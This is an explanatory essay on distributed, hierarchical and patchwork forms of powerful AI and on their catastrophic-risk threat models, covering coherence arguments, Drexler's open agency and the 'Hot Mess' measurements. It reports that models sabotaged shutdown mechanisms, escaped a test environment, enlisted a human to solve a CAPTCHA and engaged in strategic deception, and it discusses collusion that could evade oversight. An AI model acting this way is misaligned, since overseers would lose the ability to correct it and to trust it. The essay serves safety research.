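# Powerful AI systems that are not single agents: distributed, hierarchical and scale-free agency, and what they mean for catastrophic risk

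## Single agents and the other shapes a powerful AI system can take

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. It plans, uses tools, reads the results and tries again. Most agents today are built on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict and produce text. Writers on catastrophic risk from AI have mostly imagined one such agent, far more capable than people, with one set of goals. But powerful AI could also be thousands of copies of one model, a hierarchy in which some agents assign work to others, a market of agents with different owners, or an institution in which people and AI systems make decisions together and nobody controls the whole. Researchers who study distributed and hierarchical agency ask which of these forms count as agents, which are likely, and how each could go wrong. Some aim for a "scale-free" theory,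 which would apply the same principles at every level, from the parts of a mind to nation-states.

Official descriptions of loss of control allow for one AI system or several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also allows for a single system or many, and includes a route in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

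### What makes something an agent

A common answer comes from *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), which describes several ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, one works from the system's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predicts that it will act to further those goals in light of those beliefs. People do this when they play against a chess computer and predict that it will not take a knight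 because it "knows" that the capture would lead to the loss of a rook.

For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity has beliefs in the fullest sense. This criterion is generous, because the strategy works even on a thermostat, and he recalls an electrician who used it on lightning. But a simpler description predicts such cases just as well, so ascribing goals to them adds nothing. A working rule is therefore to call something an agent when ascribing goals to it predicts its behaviour well and no simpler description predicts it as well. The rule doesn't depend on size or material, so a company can qualify even if a very large computer program does not.

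Agency in this sense also comes in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, equate it with goal-directedness and find it in bacteria, football teams and governments. Their main test is whether a system adapts when its circumstances change. For example, Mr Jones runs his sprinkler to make the grass green, and if someone replaced his lawn with a kind that needs less water, he would water less. Coherence is a separate dimension, which measures how similar the system's goal is from one decision to the next. A group whose parts each adapt quickly could still score low on coherence if the parts pursue different goals.

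A unitary agent is a system that one can usefully describe as having a single set of goals and beliefs that governs everything it does. Its idealised form is the expected-utility maximiser. For each available action a, such an agent takes every possible outcome o, multiplies the probability of that outcome by its value, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

It then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a software release has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of a bug that costs 30. Releasing today is worth 8 − 6 = 2. If a week of testing secures a gain of 5, the maximiser waits. Now give the decision to two agents with the same probabilities, one of which counts the bug as a loss of only 5. For that agent releasing today is worth 7, and the two pull in opposite directions. Nothing guarantees that any single U reproduces what they end up doing together.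 (Coherence arguments, which hold that capable systems tend towards this ideal because departures from it cost them something, belong to the next section.)

### The classical threat model

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a system could cause a catastrophe. The classical one for AI is as follows.

1. Training gives a system a goal that its makers did not intend. Developers reward behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the behaviour they reward.
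2. The system seeks power as a means. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so the system has reason to gather them whatever its own goal happens to be.
3. While it is weak, it hides this. It behaves as its makers wish, because they would otherwise correct it or shut it down.
4. Once nobody can correct it, it takes control.

All four steps have to be about the same entity. The goal that training produced has to be the goal behind the takeover, and the entity that behaves well under testing has to be the one that later stops behaving well.

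Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out a fuller version of the argument in six premises about the years up to 2070. First, it will become possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and that understand what power would do for them. Second, there will be strong incentives to build them. Third, it will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power on a large scale, together causing perhaps more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith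 estimated the probability that all six premises are true at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises and includes a condition that hiding depends on: some systems will know that they are AI systems, and whether they are in training or in use.

Carlsmith's version of the argument depends less on a single agent than the four steps do. He avoids models of utility maximisation, puts less weight than other writers on one actor coming to dominate the world, and counts power-seeking "in aggregate", so many separate systems could satisfy his fifth premise. He also observes that the most powerful human actors have always been groups, and that a company with no humans in it would not be limited by human abilities and values as existing companies are. He says that his background picture might be misleading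 about the role of individuals as opposed to group agents, among other things.

There is evidence for the steps, but it is thin. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that the threat model needs. They judged loss of control to a power-seeking AI "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence and not a probability. Strategic deception, the core of step 3, had the broadest support, with several independent demonstrations, but it remains unclear whether the models were deceiving anyone in pursuit of a goal or matching patterns under artificial prompts. No study scored high on whether its findings carry over to real deployment. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict is weak evidence about those in use now. The review also doesn't cover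 the passive route to loss of control, in which people hand over decisions under competitive pressure until oversight becomes impractical.

### What "one AI" can refer to

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some consult a service running on another company's model, and a cluster of small, cheap agents probes nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's network. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the copy that approved the routing. Arbel and colleagues then ask how many AI actors the story contains. The original and its copies can be counted as one agent or as eighteen.

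The term "an AI" can refer to several things. A model is the trained network, stored as a large file of numbers called weights, and does nothing on its own. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and task. The scaffold is the software around the model: the standing instructions, the memory, the tools, and the loop that feeds results back in. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, which are called subagents when it is useful to ascribe goals to them too. Arbel and colleagues cite the makers of Kimi K2.5, who advertise that it can direct a swarm of up to 100 subagents. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophy paper on how people recognise an AI character, similarly distinguishes between the model, the conversation-level system (which may send different turns to different models) and the single execution. It adds that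 one can know exactly which processes produced a reply without knowing how many AI entities took part.

An agent's goals come from more than one of these levels. Arbel and colleagues trace them to six inputs: the training data, the rewards of alignment training, the rewards for solving checkable problems, the standing instructions, the user's request and the environment. Every copy of a model shares the first three, which come from training. The standing instructions belong to the scaffold, and the request and the environment belong to the instance. Two copies can therefore share some goals and differ on others.

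They propose counting agents by their goals, and illustrate this with twins. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's misdeeds will not deter Betty, and the law should treat them as two agents. If both are content as long as either succeeds, the law should treat them as one, and Anna will willingly confess to what Betty did. Copies of a model could resemble either pair. A copy trained to be helpful might care only that the user gets help, or it might care that it is the one helping, in which case another copy's success does not count. Nobody can yet tell which from the model's weights, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

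### Five shapes and one software company

The alternatives to a single agent differ in whether their parts are copies of one another, who owns the parts, how closely the parts are coupled, and whether there is a top-level goal. The shapes below are simplified types, and a real system may combine several.

| Shape | Parts | Owner | Coupling | Goal at the top? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated agent | None with a task of its own | One | Complete: one memory, one plan | Yes |
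| Many copies of one model | Same weights, different contexts | One developer, many users | Loose, unless the copies share messages or memory | None assigned, though training may have given all copies the same one |
| Orchestrated hierarchy | Specialised agents, on one model or several | Usually one operator | Close: the orchestrator assigns and checks the work | Yes, in the orchestrator's instructions |
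| Market of agents | Different models and scaffolds | Many | Loose: prices, contracts, messages | No |
| Mixed human and AI institution | People, AI agents, rules | Shareholders, members or a state | Varies by department | On paper; it may not govern what happens |

A company that sells accounting software has to fix bugs, build features, answer customers and set prices. If one integrated agent runs the company, a single system with one long-running memory does all of this. Its goal is stored in its weights together with that memory, and switching it off means stopping one process. The classical threat model applies here unchanged, and the main concern in that model is that the system would anticipate being switched off.

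When many copies of one model are in use, a new instance handles each bug or customer and then ends. The copies share the same weights, and each gets its task from its prompt. Ending a conversation shuts down the agent if the agent is the instance, but not if it is the model, because other copies keep running, some of them at other companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has promised to preserve the weights of its old models, partly because some models have acted to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise can reassure a system only if what Anthropic preserves shares that system's goals. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when they were told that the machine hosted their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer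 that some models extend their concern to their copies. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the models were also told in the same prompt that they would never run again, which could have increased resistance by itself.

An orchestrated hierarchy looks more like an ordinary firm. The orchestrator receives an instruction such as "raise subscription revenue", splits it up, and assigns one subagent the pricing page and another the bug list. The goal is stored in the orchestrator's instructions and planning files, and a subagent may have access only to its own part. If an operator stops the orchestrator, the subagents finish their tasks and then idle, unless one of them has permission to start new agents. Stopping only the subagents achieves little because the orchestrator can start others. If an operator replaced the orchestrator's model, the new model would read the old plan and continue.

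In the market version, hardly any company remains. One firm's agent writes the code, another's tests it, a third's sells it, and each serves its own owner. The system has no overall goal, although prices may coordinate the agents well enough that customers never notice the lack of one. No one can shut down the whole system, and if an owner withdraws one agent, a competitor's can take its place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a related problem with liability: when many agents interact, it may be hard to identify when and how a failure occurred.

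In a mixed institution of people and AI agents, human directors are still formally in charge. AI agents draft the strategy, rank the job applicants and write most of the code, and managers approve work they no longer have time to check, because rival firms do the same. The company's charter may state a goal, but pay schemes, habits and competitive pressure may explain its behaviour better. Each AI system can be switched off, but switching them all off would leave the firm unable to serve its customers. In practice, shutting down the institution means closing the firm or rebuilding it around people.

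*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) classifies agency by its nature (moral or legal), its mode (individual or collective) and its locus (human or non-human), which gives eight types. Fourie regards three as conventional: the adult as a moral agent, the adult as a legal agent, and the corporation, a non-human collective that can own property and be sued. Three are contested: the moral responsibility of a human collective such as a nation, the legal liability that might follow from it, and the moral agency of corporations. The remaining two, the individual non-human as a legal agent and as a moral one, are controversial. The integrated agent, the shape that dominates writing on catastrophe, falls among these controversial types, whereas the same software company run by a hierarchy of AI agents could act through a corporation, which the law has long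 recognised. To apply the typology, however, one must already know whether a system is an individual or a collective. It gives no way to decide this for a thousand copies, and a market with no decision procedure of its own has no obvious place in it.

There are four competing views on which of these shapes deserves the most concern. The first is that training and competition push capable systems towards becoming single integrated agents, so looser arrangements are at most a temporary stage. The second, the patchwork view, is that general capability will appear first in a group of coordinated agents, none of which has it alone. The third, found in hierarchical and scale-free accounts, is that agents, including people and AI models, consist of smaller agents and form larger ones, so a system can be both one agent and many. The fourth, gradual disempowerment, is that the danger lies in competition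 and drift within institutions, through which people could lose control even if no agent sets out to take it.

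## The view that capable systems become single coherent agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect capable AI systems to behave like agents with goals of their own, whatever their makers intend. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the book's website, they argue that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and that companies push further in this direction because customers want systems that act. Their examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model, which worked out how to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA for it, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

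Both cases show initiative within one task. The single-agent view also requires that this initiative comes to serve the same goals across tasks, and that a system with several parts ends up acting on one set of goals. Different arguments support these steps, and some are stronger than others.

### Why tools become agents, and why agents search

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, responds to a proposal to make AI safe by confining it to advice. A "tool AI" would work like Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. An "agent AI" carries out the action it has chosen. Gwern expects agents to win partly because people are slow. If human approval takes up a share h of the time for each decision, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

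1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If the human part of a task takes half the total time (h = 1/2), even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the overall speed, and a trading firm that keeps humans in the process loses to one that removes them. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, human errors, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

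Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at learning. Most examples teach a learner little that it doesn't already know, so a system that can choose its next example, experiment or calculation needs fewer of them. For example, locating a cut-off on a scale to within one part in a thousand takes on the order of a thousand randomly chosen test points, but only about ten if the learner always tests the middle of the remaining range. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool does, and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering the tool's own advice. If someone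 asks a capable tool for the best plan, the plan will use the best resources available, and one of those is the tool itself.

These arguments make a good case that AI systems will act with less and less human approval, but they don't show how many agents there will be. A firm could remove people from its decisions by installing one general agent or a thousand narrow ones, and Gwern notes that Eric Drexler expects narrow systems to outcompete general ones economically.

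*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, a LessWrong forum post that its author labels highly speculative, argues that a learning program can become an optimiser, a system that searches for whatever scores highest on a measure. Its example is a program that learns to play platform games. At first fixed reactions are enough, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. If the height of the jump varies from level to level, the program can measure it and adjust its reactions by a known rule. But levels may also combine several rules. In one level, jumping also fires a shot, some vases must stay intact, and there are spikes on the ceiling. With twenty such rules, each present or absent, there are more than a million combinations, too many for the program to memorise a reaction to each. It has to work out new reactions as it plays and choose between them by some internal standard of what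 counts as doing well, which makes it an optimiser.

In the rest of the story, this search spreads. Trying out a new reaction can be risky, so the program learns to test it first on an internal model of the level, and later to search that model for whole plans. Planning leads the program into situations that its fixed reactions never covered. Planning works better in those situations, so training gives it more weight until it governs the whole network. Several small optimisers could start up in different parts of the network, and the post predicts that with unlimited training one would win or they would merge.

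A system that solves unfamiliar problems plausibly has to search, and each search needs a measure for comparing candidate solutions. But the post treats that measure as the system's utility function, which doesn't follow, because a system could run a separate search for each task and take the measure from the user's request. To count as one agent across tasks, the system would have to use the same measure in every search. Coherence arguments try to show why it would.

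### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent for any swap it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and one cent, and the agent accepts. It then trades C and a cent for B, and B and a cent for A. The agent now holds A again and is three cents poorer. A hundred rounds cost it three dollars. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A).

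An agent that looked ahead might refuse the first trade, so philosophers use a stricter version of the argument. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) requires that the agent end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face. Writers on AI risk use such arguments to predict that sufficiently capable systems will come to behave as expected-utility maximisers, with the reasons to seek power that the classical threat model describes. They reason that inconsistent preferences waste resources, and that training, competition or the system's own efforts will remove whatever is wasteful.

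Writers often cite "coherence theorems" for this, and Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked what the cited theorems state. The best known, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, holds that an agent's preferences over gambles fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
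- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers.
- Continuity: no option is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it always outweighs everything else.

The theorem is not about losses or exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern policies that do worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Showing that agents who violate the conditions can be exploited therefore takes money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions about how the agent chooses. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they depend on the case for completeness as well.

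Completeness fails when an agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. Someone indifferent between the two would prefer the egg with the dollar.

### A committee with vetoes

Groups are an obvious source of such gaps. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes a committee in which any member can veto a change. Two members might value three options as follows, where A− is a worse version of A.

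| Option | Value to member 1 | Value to member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| A− | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 2 |

Member 1 vetoes a move from A to B because its payoff would fall from 2 to 1, and member 2 vetoes a move from B to A for the same reason. The committee also refuses to move between A− and B in either direction, because member 1 would lose 0.5 by moving to B and member 2 would lose 1.5 by moving to A−. Both members prefer A to A−.

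No trader can money-pump this committee, because it accepts a trade only if neither member loses, so no series of accepted trades can leave either member worse off. But no utility function describes its choices. Since the committee will not swap A and B in either direction, a utility function would have to give them the same value, and likewise for B and A−. A and A− would then have the same value, although the committee always prefers A. The sum of the members' values doesn't describe its choices either. The totals are 3 for A, 2 for A− and 3 for B, so a committee that maximized the total would trade A− for B, which this committee refuses to do.

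This committee keeps what it has when its members disagree, but one that had to choose without a default could still go wrong. Suppose it can either take A now or pass and choose between A− and B later. It might pass, because it doesn't prefer A to B, and then take A−, because it doesn't prefer B to A−. It would end up with A− when it could have had A. To prevent this, Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After passing on A, the committee would then have to take B. If the committee's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead, this rule blocks every money pump aimed at completeness and never makes the committee act against a preference.

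Wentworth proved a more general version for cases without uncertainty, showing that any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options match those of some committee whose members must all agree. This concerns only behaviour, so a system can act like a committee without having members. His main example is a financial market. Traders exploit any inconsistency in prices, but the market as a whole generally has no utility function, because its choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and they won't redistribute it voluntarily.

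### The deal the committee could make

Wentworth withdrew the claim in *Why Not Subagents?* after Soares persuaded him that he had overlooked something. The committee cannot lose what it has, but its vetoes make it miss gains that both members want. Suppose the committee is equally likely to start with A− or B and will receive one offer: B if it holds A−, or A if it holds B. It refuses either offer, so each member gets 1.25 on average. Now suppose that, before they know where they will start, member 1 promises not to block the move from A− to B, and member 2 promises not to block the move from B to A. The committee is then equally likely to end with A or B, and each member gets 1.5 on average.

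The promises may need adjusting. If the committee starts with B two times in three, the same deal leaves member 2 worse off, averaging 1.33 instead of the 1.5 it would get under the vetoes. *Why Not Subagents?* solves this by randomising. A fair coin toss when the members sign decides whether member 2's promise is binding. The committee then ends with B as often as it would under the vetoes, and the only change in the overall odds is that A replaces A−. Member 1's average rises from 1.17 to 1.33 and member 2's from 1.5 to 1.67.

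Once the coin has landed, the committee's choices fit a utility function if a refusal to swap in either direction counts as indifference. *Why Not Subagents?* generalises the example by arguing that whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and some third option, some deal or self-modification improves its prospects by its own standards. Only a utility maximiser's preferences leave no such improvement to make. Subagents that can bargain therefore have a reason to merge into something that acts as one agent.

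Wentworth returned to the question because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences for safety. He suggested training an agent to have a preferential gap between being shut down early and late, so that it would not give anything up to influence the timing. If capable agents have reason to close their preferential gaps, they might close this one too.

*Why Not Subagents?* admits several weak points in its argument. If the members disagree about how likely each offer is, there may be no split of the risk that suits them both. The members also ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the deal. This makes sense if a designer or a training process sets their preferences, but less sense otherwise. Bargaining can also break down. Another difficulty is that the deal has to be binding. When the committee holds B and is offered A, member 2 loses by keeping its promise,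 and if member 2 can back out, member 1 has no reason to sign.

Real markets suggest that these obstacles matter. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that if a market has no single utility function, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts, and it challenges economists who hold that view to explain why they haven't done so. Most economists do hold that view of most real markets, and financial firms have long had strong incentives to find such contracts. The most likely explanation is that many of the contracts would cost more to write and enforce than they would bring in. AI systems might find it easier to make binding promises, for instance if they can inspect or modify one another, but the argument includes no estimate of how much easier. Parts can also cooperate while keeping their own goals, as in the coalitions Richard Ngo describes. If a group of AI systems did merge, the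 merger would serve the systems that agreed to it, and the group would have no reason to give weight to people outside it.

Even if a merging argument is sound, it describes where bargaining ends up and gives little evidence of how close existing systems are to that point. Wentworth has since worked on a positive result in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), which covers a deterministic world where value depends on the final state.

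### Measuring whether failures are consistent

If capable models were becoming coherent pursuers of goals, their failures should increasingly point in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested a version of this by running the same model many times on the same task. They split its error into a systematic part and a random part:

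Error = Bias² + Variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, because its answers are right on average. A model that alternates between 10 and 14 has an average squared error of 8, half from bias and half from variance. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0, 1 and 0.5 in these three cases. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a related formula based on the probabilities a model assigns to the answers. For coding tasks, they recorded which tests the model's program passed.

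Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk, generally with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts of above-median length were much less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. They call the link between length and variance their most robust finding.

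The effect of model size was less uniform. Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion weights, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

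When the researchers averaged the answers of several runs of o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of runs and bias stayed the same. In the example with bias and variance of 4 each, averaging four independent runs leaves a bias of 4 and a variance of 1, so the incoherent share falls from 50% to 20%. A group of copies can be more consistent than any one copy, and the errors that remain are mostly ones they share. Averaging is harder for agents that act in the world, because they often cannot undo a step and try again.

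Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that their measure of incoherence has little to do with goals. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 scores as almost completely incoherent, yet it rarely errs and could pursue a goal very competently, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores as perfectly coherent. A system that hid its goals during testing would show neither kind of error until it mattered. RobertM also argues that the small networks' bias in the imitation task came from a lack of skill, so it isn't evidence of what a capable system would aim for. A commenter on the post added that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player could count as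 incoherent.

A reply from the paper's team accepted part of this. It described the quantity as consistency of errors across samples, agreed that "coherence" had misled readers, and conceded that some of the writing had overstated what follows for superintelligent systems. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding about length. It suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can, in which case the result reflects the questions and not the models.

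The measurements may still be some evidence against Yudkowsky's account. A commenter who defended the paper pointed out that, on this account, a system's abilities carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. Such a system should fail consistently, like a game-playing program that learned to run to the right when it was meant to collect a coin. Scattered failures would count against the account, though the commenter called this evidence extremely weak. It is weaker still where training rewards the wrong thing, which is how the classical threat model begins. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, and they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve when the training target itself is wrong. They ran their experiments in summer 2025, on models that newer ones have since overtaken.

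The paper's background theory raises a different problem for the view. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its researchers, had earlier asked people to rank AI models, humans, animals and organisations, and the entities that some people judged more intelligent were judged less coherent by others. The survey is weak evidence because he sent it to his friends, according to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. But the pattern is easy to recognise in organisations. A participant in the discussion of RobertM's post thought that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is plainly more capable. The participant did not find this reassuring, because ants lose out when people build on their anthill even if those people have no consistent set of goals.

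## The view that general capability will come from many limited systems

Organisations can do things that none of their members could do alone, and some researchers expect AI to become generally capable in the same way. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, developed an early version of this idea and argued that it would make advanced AI easier to control. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a newer version of Drexler's idea, the patchwork AGI hypothesis, and warned that safety research had neglected it.

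### AI research as a set of services

Many writers have imagined an "intelligence explosion" in which an AI system that is good at designing AI improves itself and so gets even better at improving itself. Drexler agrees that AI could speed up AI development enormously, but he thinks this doesn't require a system that rewrites itself. He reasons that AI can gradually automate any human task, including whatever parts of AI research still need people. By 2017 researchers were already using automated search to find better training settings, learning algorithms and network designs, though people still had to define what the search would cover.

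None of these jobs requires a system that can do everything. One system can design chips while another writes benchmarks and a third compares network designs. Each produces something the others can use, so the whole process speeds up even if no system ever modifies itself. Putting all the jobs inside one agent would not make them simpler, and the agent would also have to act independently. On this account, AI research might produce a general agent but doesn't need one.

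Drexler calls the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a task done for a client, who may be a person or another program. If a client needs a service that doesn't exist, development services interpret the request, ask questions, suggest designs, and build and test the new system. The collection as a whole is general because it can keep adding new services. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop slides, describes this picture as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

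### Ability without a drive

People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what they can already do. Drexler points out that these are different abilities. They usually go together in people, but an expert whom a drug had left unable to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a model and then releasing a frozen version, which can work without changing. So even if a training method could teach any skill, each released system need not have every skill, and a very skilled system need not be able to alter itself.

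Neither ability includes a drive to pursue any particular goal. A translation program would translate better if it understood psychology, history and chemistry, and Drexler imagines one with superhuman knowledge of the world. Its task would still be to turn one text into another. If its developers trained it to use little computation as well as to translate well, it would be penalized for any computation it used on something else.

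Drexler challenges the second step of the classical threat model, in which a system seeks power because power helps with almost any goal. He argues that this reasoning applies to goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future. Suppose instead that an agent has until Friday and a fixed budget to produce a design. Money that arrives on Saturday is worth nothing to it, and raising it would take time away from the design.

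In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), Drexler explains why people nevertheless expect intelligent systems to want to survive. Every animal descends from ancestors that stayed alive long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation shaped all its abilities. By contrast, training adjusts a model to do better at tasks, and the model's survival is not part of the score. He grants that language models learn from text about people who want to live and gain power, and can reproduce this behaviour in some contexts. But he thinks developers can change such learned patterns more easily than they could change a basic drive.

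An agent with a deadline has less reason to seek power, but it still has some. If its task is due on Friday, being switched off on Wednesday would stop it from finishing, and extra computing power on Tuesday might help. In tests by Palisade Research, o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, which suggests that models can act to avoid being switched off, whatever the origin of that behaviour. Drexler's answer is to limit each agent's authority and make it economise on resources. Safety then depends partly on those limits, which someone has to choose and enforce.

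He also argues that the burden of proof is unequal, because anyone who claims that all sufficiently capable AI will become dangerously autonomous is making a universal claim, which one workable alternative would refute. That is correct, but companies won't necessarily use a safe design just because one exists. An agent that could earn money with almost no supervision would be valuable to its owner, even if a set of bounded services could do all the productive work.

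### The open agency model

Drexler later described his alternative as an "open agency", in which separate systems propose plans, assess them and carry them out. Suppose the accounting software company from the first section wants to raise its subscription revenue. In an orchestrated hierarchy, one orchestrator might devise the plan, assign the work and judge the results. An open agency would divide up these jobs:

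1. Several models receive the goal as a prompt and draft different plans.
2. Other models look for flaws and compare the costs and risks.
3. Managers choose a plan or ask for new ones.
4. Separate agents carry out parts of the plan, each with its own schedule and budget.
5. Further systems monitor the results, and the managers revise the plan.

The company would discard most of the drafts. Other systems have to assess a plan and carry it out, so the planner must write it down, whereas a single agent could keep its plan to itself. If one model drafted a plan to raise revenue by making subscriptions almost impossible to cancel, the critics and managers would both have a chance to stop it.

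A highly capable model could fill any of the roles. As Drexler puts it, "Division of labor does not imply division of competence". Critics have objected that splitting AI into services either leaves out the core of intelligence or concentrates so much of it in one part that this part is as hard to align with human intentions as a single AGI. The open agency model allows for such a part, but relies on the other parts not helping it to deceive the people in charge. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that collusion is unlikely when systems compete to offer better plans and sharper criticisms, differ in training, and can communicate only in limited ways.

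How much this protects the company depends on the critics. If the planners and critics are copies of one model, they may overlook the same flaws. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several runs of one model, the random errors shrank but the shared ones remained. Generating many drafts also gives bad plans more chances to get through. If 20 out of 100 drafts are harmful and the critics catch 95% of them, on average one harmful plan still reaches the managers. They may well choose it if its harmful feature also makes it look profitable.

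Drexler expects human managers to keep control of strategic decisions, because the stakes are high, speed matters less than in tactical decisions, and managers can evaluate the advice they receive. This is plausible while projects are slow. But if AI cuts 99 days of work to one, a day of review takes half the total time, and firms face the competitive pressure Gwern described to stop waiting for human approval.

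### How a patchwork could become general

Unlike an open agency, which someone has to design, a patchwork could form without a designer. The DeepMind researchers suggest that general capability may first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills and access to different tools. They present this as a possibility worth preparing for, not as a forecast.

For example, several limited agents could together produce a report on a company's finances. A coordinating agent that writes well receives the request and asks a second agent, which has a search tool, to find the company's official filings. A third agent, which specialises in reading documents, extracts the revenue and profit figures. A fourth runs code to calculate the trends and returns the results to the coordinator, which writes the report.

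Suppose each agent succeeds at its own part 95% of the time but at any other part only 20% of the time. If these chances are independent, an agent working alone would complete the whole report less than 1% of the time:

0.95 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.008

A group that never loses anything when work changes hands would succeed about 81% of the time:

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

Real groups lose some work when one agent hands it to another. An agent may misunderstand a request, or return a table that the next agent cannot read. In this example, work changes hands four times. If each handover succeeds 90% of the time, the group's success rate falls to about 53%. Raising the success rate of each handover to 99% brings the group back up to about 78%, although no agent has become better at its own job.

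Shared protocols can improve handovers by giving agents a common format for requests and replies. In November 2024, Anthropic released one for connecting AI systems to sources of data, the Model Context Protocol. A market could then let agents advertise their skills, charge for their work and build up reputations, so that a coordinator could find and hire agents its owner has never heard of. Every new agent would add a skill that the others could buy. The network would become generally capable once it could assemble a suitable team for almost any task. This might happen without anyone noticing, because no developer would have released a generally capable model.

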